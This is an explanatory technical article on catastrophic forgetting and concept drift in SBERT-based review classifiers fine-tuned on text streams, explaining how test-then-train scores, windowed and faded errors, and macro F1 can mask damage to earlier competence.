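# Catastrophic forgetting and concept drift when language models are fine-tuned on text streams, and how test-then-train evaluation measures them

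## Text streams, concept drift and forgetting: the background

A text stream is a sequence of texts that arrive in time order, one by one or in small batches, with no fixed end. Examples include guest reviews on a rental site, posts on a social network and articles from a news agency. Programs that process such streams often label each text, for example as positive or negative, or with one to five stars.

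Suppose a company uses a language model, trained years ago, to sort guest reviews into positive, neutral and negative as they come in. The model makes more mistakes than it used to because guests now use new words and complain about new things. An engineer could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of recent reviews. This might bring the model up to date, or it might damage things the model did well before. The company may not notice the damage, because the standard score for this kind of task measures performance only on current text.

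Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the texts and their labels. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of previously learned abilities caused by training on new data. Garcia, Koerich and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sampling Methods for Fine-tuning SentenceBERT in Text Streams*, studied fine-tuning on streams of Airbnb reviews from New York City and Yelp reviews of businesses. After fine-tuning mid-stream, some of their systems scored better than the version with no fine-tuning, and others scored clearly worse.

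### How the system works

Garcia (2025), in *Concept Drift Adaptation for SentenceBERT Models in Text Stream Classification Settings*, sets out the usual design:

1. A text arrives, and the program cleans it, for instance by removing special characters.
2. An encoder, which is a language model that turns a text into a vector, produces the text's embedding: a list of numbers whose length is the same for every text.
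3. An incremental classifier reads the embedding and predicts a label.
4. The true label arrives.
5. The classifier adjusts itself to the embedding and its true label. Some systems also pass the result to a drift detector, an algorithm that signals when a monitored quantity, usually the error rate, has changed.

Only the classifier learns from every item. The encoder stays the same until someone fine-tunes it, and Garcia found that most published systems never fine-tune theirs, because doing so takes a lot of computation and delays processing of the stream. In the Airbnb and Yelp experiments, the classifier was an incremental support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes in the embedding space and shifts it as labelled reviews come in. Fine-tuning the encoder can move all the embeddings at once, and the classifier then has to adapt a boundary it learned from the old ones.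 A classifier that adapts quickly can partly make up for an encoder that is out of date or that fine-tuning has damaged.

In step 4, Garcia implicitly assumes that the true label is available as soon as the classifier has made its prediction. That is reasonable for star ratings, which customers submit together with the text. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* that in other settings the label comes late or never. The update then has to wait.

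The encoder in these experiments is a version of Sentence-BERT (SBERT). Its output has a fixed length, which avoids a problem with representing texts by word counts. A word-counting program that fixes its vocabulary early cannot represent words that first appear later. If it extends the vocabulary instead, its vectors change length, which most classifiers cannot handle.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced SBERT, a model built from the 2018 language model BERT. BERT scores the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes one run for each of the 49,995,000 pairs, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor. SBERT processes each sentence once and averages BERT's output vectors into a single embedding. The embeddings can then be compared using simple geometry. Computing all 10,000 embeddings takes about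 five seconds.

To make the embeddings meaningful, Reimers and Gurevych trained two copies of BERT with identical weights on pairs of sentences. A small output layer used the two embeddings, u and v, and their difference |u − v| to predict whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The training set held about a million such pairs and no star ratings, so the usefulness of SBERT embeddings for sorting reviews is a by-product. The encoder can still process a new word because BERT splits any word outside its vocabulary into fragments (six for "hypothyroidism"), but the embedding then depends on fragments whose own meanings may conflict.

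Stream learning has constraints that ordinary machine learning does not. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict version, in which the system processes each item once, spends very little time on it, uses memory that grows much more slowly than the stream, and can give a prediction at any moment. Fine-tuning fits these constraints badly. Garcia and colleagues stored the first 50,000 reviews in a buffer, drew between 500 and 5,000 of them, and trained the encoder on that sample for ten passes, which breaks the single-pass rule.

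Fine-tuning added moderately to the running time. The system processed 200,000 Airbnb reviews in about 497 seconds without fine-tuning, or 2.5 milliseconds per review. One variant that fine-tuned on 5,000 randomly drawn reviews took about 549 seconds. The system could have labelled about 21,000 more reviews in the extra 52 seconds. A large social network might receive posts that fast, though no rental site receives reviews at that rate.

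### Concept drift

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term to Schlimmer and Granger, who introduced it in 1986. The definition now in general use comes from Gama and colleagues. Write x for a text, y for its label, and p(x, y) for the probability that the stream delivers that text with that label. Concept drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if, for at least one x,

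p(x, y) at t₀ ≠ p(x, y) at t₁.

The joint probability of a text x and its label y is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes which texts arrive and p(y|x) describes which label belongs to a given text. Virtual drift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same, and real drift is a change in p(y|x).

Gama and colleagues illustrate virtual and real drift with a stream of property news and a reader who is looking for a flat. Articles on dwellings are relevant to this reader and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the writing style, the drift is virtual, because the texts look different but the same topics remain relevant. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the drift is real, because articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwellings no longer are, although the articles themselves have not changed.

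Changes in the meaning of words can have the same effect. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, give the example of "awful", which was associated with "majestic" and "solemn" in the 1850s but with "terrible" and "horrible" by the 1900s. Their review also cites shifts that took only weeks or even hours.

The two kinds are harder to separate than the formula suggests, because a change in the proportions of the classes, or label shift, can alter p(y|x) for ambiguous texts. Suppose that 20% of neutral reviews and 2% of positive reviews consist of the words "it was fine". If one review in five is neutral and the rest are positive, a review with those words has a 71% probability of being neutral. If the share of neutral reviews falls to one in twenty, that probability drops to 34%, so the best guess changes from neutral to positive even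 though neither group of guests has changed how it writes.

Partly for this reason, Žliobaitė saw no practical point in separating real from virtual drift. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about the next prediction, since the model may need an update in both cases. Cossu and colleagues insist on the distinction because they also care about what the model should keep. After virtual drift the old rule still holds, so forgetting it has no benefit, whereas after real drift the rule is wrong for at least some texts, and a model that still applied it to them would make mistakes. They therefore define virtual drift by whether earlier items would still get their earlier labels, and judging forgetting requires this definition.

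The Airbnb reviews come without sentiment labels, so Garcia and colleagues labelled them with a separate, fixed sentiment model. Because that model gives the same text the same label in any year, any drift in the original Airbnb stream must be virtual. An encoder that forgets what it learned from the older reviews has therefore lost knowledge that was still correct.

Drift also follows different courses over time, and Žliobaitė explains most of them through one reader of online news:

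- Abrupt drift: the reader gets an assignment to write about meat prices in New Zealand, and from that day wants articles on them.
- Gradual drift: the reader thinks of buying a flat and chooses property news more and more often. Old and new interests exist side by side for a while, and the new one slowly takes over.
- Recurring drift: an interest in the biographies of Formula 1 drivers comes back after races, but on no fixed day.

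Incremental drift, the remaining pattern, passes through a series of intermediate states, each close to the one before, as when a word like "awful" shifts from one sense to another. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) separates it from gradual drift because it has no clear boundary between the old state and the new, though some researchers treat it as a type of gradual drift.

A single odd text is noise, and the model doesn't need to adapt to it. But the first few texts of a gradual drift look just like noise.

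### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers discovered catastrophic forgetting in small neural networks in the late 1980s. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 single-digit addition problems that contained a one until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems that contained a two. After a single round of training on the new problems, the network no longer answered the old ones correctly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

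In a second experiment they repeated a 1959 study in which people learned one list of paired items and then a conflicting list. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people retained about half of the first list, but the network retained almost none of it. The network learned both lists without difficulty when it trained on them together, so the loss came from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity. In 1990 Ratcliff reported similar losses in both small and large networks and found that adding hidden units did not help.

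These results illustrate what researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network needs plasticity to learn new material and stability to keep the old, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. It is unclear how far the early results apply to modern encoders. McCloskey and Cohen's network was trained only on a few addition problems, whereas an encoder like SBERT has had extensive prior training. McRae and Hetherington argued in 1993 that prior training on a broad sample of a domain reduces interference.

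Forgetting is easy to confuse with going stale. A stale model has not changed at all; the stream has moved away from it. The difference shows up when someone tests the same system on old and new texts. In the following invented example, the figures are percentages of correct labels:

| State of the system | Held-out reviews from 2019 | Reviews from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in 2019, unchanged since | 80 | 70 |
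| After fine-tuning on reviews from 2026 | 65 | 78 |

The first row shows a stale system, which performs as well as ever on reviews from 2019 but worse on those from 2026. The second row shows forgetting. Fine-tuning raised the score on current reviews by eight points but lowered it on the old ones by fifteen. The 2019 column requires a retention test, which scores the updated model on held-out data from an earlier period or task. A company that tests only on current reviews would see a rise from 70 to 78 and consider the update a success.

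Forgetting older text might be appropriate. If guests will never again write as they did in 2019, the fifteen points lost on text from that year don't matter in practice. If real drift has changed the labelling rule, the old labels are out of date, and a lower score against them can even be a sign that the model has adapted successfully. The loss matters when the older kind of text is still valid and may return, as it does under recurring drift.

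### Test-then-train evaluation, accuracy and macro F1

Ordinary machine learning sets aside a part of the data for testing. A stream offers no natural place for that cut, as the Lamarr Institute's *Learning From Data Streams* explains, so researchers use every item twice:

1. Predict the label of the text that has just arrived.
2. Compare the prediction with the true label and update the score.
3. Train on the text and its label, then move on to the next text.

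In test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, the system makes a prediction on each item before training on it. The test items are whatever the stream delivers at that moment, so losing a skill can lower the score only if texts that require that skill still arrive.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a misleading metric when one class is much larger than the others, as is normal for reviews. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews are positive and 10 are negative. Classifier A calls every review positive. Classifier B finds 8 of the 10 negative reviews but also calls 10 positive reviews negative. A gets 90 right and B gets 88, so A has the higher accuracy even though it finds none of the negative reviews.

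Macro F1 corrects this. For each class, precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. The F1 score of the class is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. By convention, a class that the classifier never predicts correctly gets an F1 of zero.

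| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, positive | F1, negative | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always positive) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| B (finds 8 of 10 complaints) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Garcia and colleagues chose macro F1 because both of their datasets are imbalanced. In one setup, they used an encoder without fine-tuning it and trained the classifier on every review. The average macro F1 was 75.13 out of 100 on Airbnb, which has three classes, and 44.60 on Yelp, where the system had to predict the exact star rating.

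## How test-then-train scores are computed and what they estimate

The macro F1 of 75.13 on the Airbnb stream summarizes 200,000 predictions, including those the classifier made before it had learned much. If fine-tuning damages an encoder, a score like this may or may not fall, depending on how the averaging works and which texts arrive after the update.

### From weather forecasts to text streams

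Test-then-train evaluation comes from statistics, where Dawid (1984) presented the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, give the example of a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain for each coming day and sees whether it rains before making the next forecast. Anyone can later compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

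In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid requires the forecaster to commit to each forecast before seeing the outcome, a rule he calls "no peeping". It makes no difference whether a theory, a computer program or a hunch produced the forecast. Under what he calls the weak prequential principle, the assessment may depend only on the forecasts the system issued and the outcomes that followed, not on how the system would have done on some other sequence.

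One of his examples shows that a forecaster can predict well with a wrong model. In it, every pair of numbers in a series has the same positive correlation, as happens when one random offset shifts the whole series. A forecaster who wrongly treats the numbers as independent will estimate the correlation as zero, however long the series gets, and the estimate of the underlying mean will not converge to the true value either. But the forecasts of the next number still become about as good as those from the true model, because the average of the series so far already includes the offset. This forecaster therefore succeeds by the prequential standard, although the same estimates would be wrong for a new series with a different offset.

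The approach suits streams because the test material stays current, whereas a fixed test set would go out of date. It also wastes no labelled items. Cross-validation, the usual way to reuse data, splits a dataset into parts and, for each part, tests a model trained on the others. In his tutorial *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid points out that two observations can then each help predict the other. On a stream of reviews, that would mean using reviews from May to predict the labels of reviews from April.

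In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, which extends their 2009 conference paper, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) argued for prequential evaluation in stream mining. They argued that cross-validation does not apply when both the data and the model keep changing, and that a plain average over the whole stream is a poor way to track such a model. They proposed two alternatives to the plain average that give more weight to recent items.

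### Cumulative, windowed and faded scores

Number the items 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let eₖ be the loss on item k: 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cumulative error at item i is the mean of all losses so far:

P(i) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ) / i.

Accuracy is 1 − P(i). A program does not have to store the old losses, because it can update the mean as each item arrives:

P(i) = (eᵢ + (i − 1) · P(i − 1)) / i.

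The windowed error uses only the last w items:

P_w(i) = (eᵢ₋w₊₁ + … + eᵢ) / w.

Every item in the window counts equally, and an item that leaves it stops counting. The program must keep the last w losses in memory so that it can subtract the oldest one.

The faded error gives item k the weight α^(i−k), where α is slightly below 1:

P_α(i) = (eᵢ + α·eᵢ₋₁ + α²·eᵢ₋₂ + … + α^(i−1)·e₁) / (1 + α + α² + … + α^(i−1)).

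The score can be computed from two running totals, a numerator and a denominator. For each new item, the program multiplies both totals by α, then adds the new loss to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. The denominator approaches 1/(1 − α), which is a rough measure of how many recent items the score reflects. This is 1,000 items for α = 0.999 and about 333 for α = 0.997. The weights decline gradually, so with α = 0.999, an item 1,000 places back still has 37% of the weight of the newest one.

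Both alternatives require choosing a parameter, either the window length or the fading factor α. A shorter window responds faster to change but fluctuates more. Gama and colleagues calculate that when the error rate is near one half, which is the worst case, a 1,000-item window gives an estimate within about three percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. Narrowing that to one point takes 10,000 items. Fading involves the same trade-off. If the losses are independent, a faded score with α = 0.999 fluctuates about as much as a 2,000-item window, since older items still contribute a little.

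### What the scores converge to

In *Beating the Hold-Out*, Blum, Kalai and Langford compared test-then-train on m items, which they call progressive validation, with a conventional test on m items set aside, known as a holdout. They made the strong assumption that items are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the same bound on the estimation error holds for both methods, so testing on items that later become training data does not make the estimate less reliable. The models in the sequence depend on earlier test items, but the proof only needs each new item to be independent of the model about to predict it.

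A holdout estimates the error of the final model, whereas progressive validation estimates the average error of all the models produced during training. Blum and colleagues describe a learning problem in which these two errors differ widely. Each item has many yes-or-no features, one of which always equals the label. The learner discards every feature that has disagreed with a label and predicts by majority vote of the rest. Each item eliminates about half of the remaining wrong features, and the vote is little better than chance until only a few are left. With 1,024 features, reaching that point takes about ten items. On average, close to a quarter of the first twenty predictions would be wrong, although the model at item 20 is hardly ever wrong.

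Because the cumulative error includes early mistakes, it overstates the current error of a learner that is still improving. The Lamarr Institute calls the early phase a cold start, because the model has to predict before it has seen any data.

Gama and colleagues proved that the holdout error and the cumulative error both converge to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the data. The windowed error also converges to it if the window is large enough, and the faded error does so approximately. With a fixed window size, the windowed error keeps fluctuating because it always averages the same number of random losses. Gama and colleagues also used a standard inequality to calculate that 18,444 independent items are enough to put a mean within one percentage point of its expected value with 95% probability.

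In their experiments, they trained an incremental decision tree ten times on each of four artificial streams without drift. The windowed and faded errors quickly approached the holdout error, and the window size or α made little difference. The cumulative error stayed somewhat higher, as the theory predicts.

The proofs assume stationary data, independent items and a consistent learner, meaning one whose error converges to the Bayes error as it sees more data. A text stream with concept drift violates the first assumption. The usual system for text streams, a linear classifier trained on an encoder's embeddings, probably violates the third. If the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to a complaint and a joke, the classifier cannot separate them, however many reviews it trains on. At best, its error approaches the lowest rate a linear classifier can achieve with those embeddings. The proofs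 therefore show that the formulas are sound when nothing changes, but provide little evidence about how they behave after an update.

### How the cumulative score dilutes an update

Suppose a system has accuracy a until an update at item s, and accuracy a + d from then on. At a later item t, the system has made s predictions with the old accuracy and t − s with the new one. The expected cumulative accuracy is

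(s·a + (t − s)·(a + d)) / t = a + d·(t − s)/t.

The update changes the cumulative score by d multiplied by the share of the stream that came after it. The following table applies this to an update that lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.76:

| Update at item | Score read at item | Share of items after the update | Cumulative accuracy | True accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60,000 | 17% | 0.793 | 0.76 |
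| 50,000 | 200,000 | 75% | 0.770 | 0.76 |
| 150,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 0.790 | 0.76 |
| 190,000 | 200,000 | 5% | 0.798 | 0.76 |

The damage is the same in every row, but the final score falls by three points after the early update and by only a fifth of a point after the latest one. In each case the cumulative score overstates the system's current performance, whereas it understates the performance of a learner that is still improving.

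Garcia and colleagues scheduled their fine-tuning at item 50,000 of 200,000 because its effects would be easier to spot there than at the end of the stream. By the formula, a lasting change in accuracy would change the final score by three quarters as much, while a temporary change would barely affect it. If accuracy fell by four percentage points for 5,000 items and then recovered because the classifier had adapted to the new embeddings, the final score would be only 0.1 percentage points lower.

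A 1,000-item window that contains only predictions made after the update has an expected value of 0.76. Its standard error, the typical size of its random fluctuation, is about 0.013 if the items are independent. A fall from a well-established 0.80 is therefore about three standard errors, large enough to notice but not by a wide margin. Anyone who watches the window constantly will also see false alarms. A stream of 200,000 items contains 200 separate windows, and even if the system never changed, about five of them would fall more than two standard errors below the true accuracy by chance.

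Dilution also makes it harder for programs that monitor the score to detect drift. Gama and colleagues fed the cumulative, windowed and faded errors to the Page-Hinkley test, a drift detector that adds up how far a quantity exceeds its running average and signals a change when the sum passes a threshold. They ran two versions of a decision-tree learner on four artificial streams, each with one abrupt drift. With the cumulative error, the test detected the drift in only one of the eight combinations, on average 19,698 items late. In that combination, the delay was 1,069 items with a 1,000-item window and 836 items with the faded error (α = 0.997). With the windowed and faded errors, the test also detected the drift in the other seven combinations, except in a few runs of one of them.

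They took the results as some evidence that fading is faster than a window, but that depends on which settings are compared. A faded score with α = 0.999 fluctuates about as much as a score from a 2,000-item window, and it had the shorter delay in four of the eight combinations and the longer delay in the other four. Whether old items are discounted at all seems to matter much more than whether it is done by fading or with a window.

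For accuracy, readers can undo the dilution if they know the cumulative accuracy at items s and t. They multiply each accuracy by its item number, subtract the earlier product from the later one, and divide by t − s, which gives the accuracy on the items after s, up to and including t. In the first row of the table, this is (60,000 × 0.7933 − 50,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 ≈ 0.76. Readers cannot do this if a paper reports only the final score, and the calculation does not work for macro F1 even with both scores.

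### Why cumulative macro F1 is not an average of its parts

A program that computes cumulative macro F1 keeps three running counts for each class: how many items belonged to it, how many times the system predicted it, and how many of those predictions were correct. In terms of these counts, the F1 score of the class is

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (true members + predicted members).

Because the counts cover the whole stream, each period influences a class's F1 in proportion to how often the class occurred or was predicted in that period. These proportions differ between classes, so the average F1 over the classes can lie outside the range of the scores for the separate periods.

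In this invented example, the common and rare classes swap halfway through a stream of 2,000 reviews. The classifier learns to favour whichever class is common at the time, so in each half it correctly classifies 860 of the 900 reviews in the common class and 50 of the 100 in the rare class.

| Part of the stream | Positive / negative reviews | Accuracy | F1, positive | F1, negative | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
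| First half | 900 / 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Second half | 100 / 900 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Whole stream | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The cumulative macro F1 rises from 0.74 to 0.91, although the system is no better in the second half than in the first. Any drift that changes the class mix can have this effect, so a rise in macro F1 during a simulated drift may not mean that the system has improved.

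Pooling can also hide damage. Suppose fine-tuning ruins the system's ability to recognise neutral reviews, but most neutral reviews in the stream arrived before the update. The few later failures add little to the counts for the neutral class, so its F1 hardly changes. A windowed macro F1 avoids this problem but is noisier when a class is rare. If 5% of reviews are neutral, a 1,000-item window contains only about 50 of them, so the neutral F1, which makes up a third of the macro F1 in a three-class task, will fluctuate strongly.

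### Current text and earlier text

If an item is a fresh draw from the current distribution, its expected loss is the current model's average loss on current text. A windowed or faded score averages this quantity over recent items, and the cumulative score averages it over the whole history. The fresh-draw assumption can fail, for instance when neighbouring items tend to share a label or when labels arrive late.

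Forgetting is a drop in accuracy on the earlier kind of text, which has a different distribution from the text arriving now. Let f be the model before an update and f′ the model after it, and let A_old(f) be the accuracy of f on the earlier kind of text. The update has caused forgetting if A_old(f′) is well below A_old(f). The next-item score estimates A_now(f′), the accuracy of f′ on the text arriving now. The two accuracies need not move together.

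This is by design under the weak prequential principle, which excludes from the assessment how a system would behave on texts that the stream is not currently delivering. A retention test collects predictions on those texts. The exclusion makes sense for Dawid's purpose, which was to judge forecasters by their record, but an engineer who wants to know what an encoder can still do needs the excluded information.

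How much the next-item score reveals depends on how much of the earlier text still arrives. Let q be the share of current items that come from the earlier distribution, with the same labelling rule as before. The change in next-item accuracy caused by the update is then

q × (change on earlier text) + (1 − q) × (change on new text).

In the invented example of the system trained in 2019, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old reviews by 15 points and raised it on new ones by 8. Next-item accuracy therefore changes by 8 − 23q points, where q is the fraction of old reviews in the stream. If one review in ten is old, the score rises by 5.7 points and the update looks like a clear success. The score falls only if old reviews make up more than about 35% of the stream.

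When q = 1, the text is stationary and the two measures coincide, because any damage to the earlier competence is also damage to the current one and lowers the next-item score by the full amount. When q = 0, the next-item score contains no information about forgetting.

Under recurring drift, q changes over time. Suppose the old kind of review disappears at the time of the update and returns at item 150,000. The 15-point loss becomes visible only then, possibly long after the update that caused it and after other changes to the system. The loss may also be brief. If the classifier recovers steadily over 5,000 items, accuracy falls by about 13.5 points in the first 1,000-item window after the return, but cumulative accuracy at item 200,000 is lower by only about 0.2 points. A final cumulative score may therefore barely reflect the loss, even when the stream tests the old competence.

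An evaluator can also compute a separate score for items in the stream that resemble the earlier text, such as reviews that mention skiing. Dawid and Vovk allow scores over a selected subsequence, as long as the rule that selects an item does not use its outcome. The separate score isolates the change on earlier text, but the sample is small. If one item in ten qualifies, a 1,000-item window contains 100 of them. The standard error at an accuracy of 0.80 is then 0.04, so a loss of 15 points would stand out but a loss of 4 would not.

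Cossu and colleagues measured both quantities in one experiment, using images instead of text. A small neural network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. It saw one pair of digits at a time, and at each abrupt virtual drift a new pair replaced the old one. They scored next-item performance over a 1,000-item window, which they emptied at each drift to exclude results on the previous digits. They also saved the model after each pair and tested it on held-out images of all the digits it had seen so far.

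The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for guessing. A network without any protection against forgetting did well on the next items, slightly better than a network that kept rehearsing stored images of earlier digits. On held-out images of earlier digits, the unprotected network's kappa fell by an average of 0.77 from its level right after training on those digits, while the rehearsing network's fell by 0.04. Choosing between the two by next-item score would therefore have favored the network that forgot far more. The formula predicts this result because the earlier digits never came back during the stream, so q was zero for each old pair.

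The gap can be just as large in real-world data. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) trained only the last layer of a classifier, using only the most recent images from a stream of landmark photographs. The classifier reached 82% accuracy on the next images in the stream, partly because neighbouring photographs often had the same label. After the stream ended, it correctly classified only 5% of held-out images from the whole period.

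### Total cost and fair comparison

Multiplying the cumulative error by the number of items gives the total number of mistakes. In the example of the update at item 50,000, a final accuracy of 0.77 means 46,000 mistakes in 200,000 predictions, against 40,000 if accuracy had stayed at 0.80. If every mistake costs a company about the same, the 6,000 extra mistakes measure the total harm from the update, including any temporary damage before the model recovered. This calculation doesn't require a window size or a fading factor. Dawid and Vovk also use cumulative loss to compare forecasters. In their approach, one can reject a forecaster if a rival's advantage in total loss grows without limit.

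The total is less useful for showing when one system overtakes another. Gama and colleagues compared two classifiers, one of which relearned its model whenever it detected a drift, on an artificial stream with several drifts. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one of the two systems gets wrong. Computed over the whole stream, the test statistic rose above the significance threshold and stayed there, regardless of how the two systems performed later. Windowed and faded versions of the statistic followed the changes in performance, but whether the difference was significant depended on the fading factor.

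Comparisons of this kind work best when both systems process the same items. An engineer can run a copy without the update alongside the updated system. This distinguishes damage caused by the update from a change in the stream, because an influx of difficult reviews lowers both scores. It also reduces noise. Suppose that, over 1,000 reviews, only the updated system is wrong on 70 and only the old copy is wrong on 30. The updated system's accuracy is four points lower, and McNemar's statistic is (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16, far above the 6.6 required for significance at the 1% level. Comparing one window before the update with one after it would give the same four-point difference, but with a standard error of nearly two points.

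Garcia and colleagues ran each combination of fine-tuning method and text selection five times, drawing a new stream from the original reviews for every run. Some of the difference between two combinations may therefore come from the reviews each received. Without fine-tuning, the final macro F1 on Airbnb ranged from 74.86 to 75.50 across the five runs, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two single runs could come from the choice of reviews alone.

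## Why an update damages earlier competence, and experiments that re-test old tasks

In the digit experiment by Cossu and colleagues, training on later digits was enough to make the unprotected network forget the earlier ones. This can happen because a neural network uses the same weights to process every input, so a change that corrects the output for one text also shifts the outputs for others.

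### What one training step does to the old loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient g of the loss lists how fast it rises as each weight increases. A training step on a new text moves the weights w by δ = −η·g_new, where η is the step size. For a small step, the loss on an old text changes by approximately

g_old · δ + ½ δᵀ H_old δ = −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² g_newᵀ H_old g_new.

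The first-order term depends on the product of the old and new gradients. If they point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the step also lowers the old loss, but if they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. The second-order term contains H_old, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the old loss curves. When the model has fully learned the old text, g_old is zero and only this curvature term remains. The curvature at this minimum cannot be negative, so to this approximation a step can only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged.

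A model with two weights illustrates both terms. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. The input x₁ is 1 if a review contains the word "cool" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for "shower". The old review contains only "cool" and has the target 1, so x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The starting weights, (1, 0), predict this target exactly. The new review complains of a cool shower, so x = (1, 1) and y = 0. The model predicts 1, so its error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). A step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The model now correctly predicts 0 for the new review, but its prediction for the old review has dropped from 1 to 0.5, and its loss on that review has risen from 0 to 0.125.

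All of that rise comes from curvature, because the old gradient was zero. The table also includes a variant in which the new review shares no words with the old one, and another in which the model had only half learned the old review.

| Starting weights | New item | Weights after the step | Rise in old loss | First-order part | Curvature part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x = (1, 1), y = 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
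| (1, 0) | x = (0, 1), y = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | x = (1, 1), y = 0 | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

The weights (1, −1) would have fitted both the old review and the complaint. The step missed that solution because it lowered both weights equally, and nothing in the complaint shows that "cool" on its own should keep its value. Smaller steps would not have helped, because repeating them until the error on the complaint vanished would have led along the same line to the same weights, (0.5, −0.5).

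In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) measured the two terms in small image networks trained on one two-class task and then another. When the network had learned the old task well (97 to 99% accuracy), the first-order term made up 10 to 35% of the terms' combined size after twenty steps on the new task. In a weaker network (78% accuracy), its share was 23% when the tasks shared the same two outputs and 57% when each task had its own.

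Sharing outputs had a much larger effect on forgetting. The well-trained networks lost about one point of accuracy on the old task on average with separate outputs, but 19 to 35 points with shared outputs. A review stream resembles the shared case because it uses the same labels throughout. However, "positive" means much the same before and after an update, whereas Kwapong's shared outputs stood for unrelated pictures.

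Language models are usually pretrained for long enough that the gradient of their original loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) both conclude that curvature accounts for most of the forgetting. This reasoning applies to the model's original training task. SBERT was trained on sentence pairs, not star ratings, so the gradient of its loss on old reviews may be far from zero. In that case, the first-order term of the change in loss matters and can have either sign, so fine-tuning on new reviews might even improve predictions for old ones.

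The damage is often concentrated in the upper layers of the network. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, fine-tuned a 24-layer BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then restored the original weights layer by layer, starting from the top, and tested the model on its original task of predicting missing words. Restoring about ten layers was often enough to recover the original ability. Failed fine-tuning runs showed much more damage than successful ones. Since an embedding comes out of the top layer, changes there affect the classifier directly.

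### Lost information and a mismatched classifier

A system with an encoder and a classifier can fail at an old task for two reasons. The encoder may have lost information, so that it gives nearly the same embedding to texts it used to separate. Or the embeddings may have moved while the classifier's boundary stayed where it was.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. Positive reviews lie around (1, 0), negative reviews lie around (−1, 0), and the classifier labels a review positive if its first coordinate is above zero. Fine-tuning rotates the whole space by half a turn. The positive reviews now lie around (−1, 0) and the negative reviews around (1, 0), so the classifier mislabels every review. The distances between embeddings have not changed, and a classifier with the opposite rule would label every review correctly. If fine-tuning had instead moved all the reviews to a single point,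 no classifier could have told them apart.

Accuracy on old texts falls in both cases. To find out which has happened, an evaluator can refit the classifier:

1. Freeze the updated encoder.
2. Use it to compute new embeddings of labelled texts from the old period.
3. Train a new classifier on these embeddings.
4. Test it on held-out old texts, and compare the result with that of a classifier fitted in the same way to the encoder from before the update.

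If the refitted classifier does as well as it did with the earlier encoder, the damage was a mismatch between the updated encoder and the old classifier. If it does worse, that suggests the encoder lost information. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the drop in the system's accuracy without refitting "shallow forgetting" and the drop in the refitted classifier's accuracy "deep forgetting".

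In language models, mismatch seems to account for most of the loss on old tasks. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) fine-tuned models on 15 tasks in a row, each with a new set of categories for sorting users' requests. Accuracy on the categories seen so far fell from about 98% to 10%. With a refitted classifier, accuracy barely fell after the second task. The old classifier had failed because training only on new categories pushed its weights for the old categories out of position.

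In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT on five text-classification datasets in turn, including Amazon and Yelp reviews. Earlier work had found that a BERT model trained this way may score almost zero on its first task. Tao and colleagues froze the encoder after the last task and fitted five new classifiers. Across four task orders, average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained on all five datasets together.

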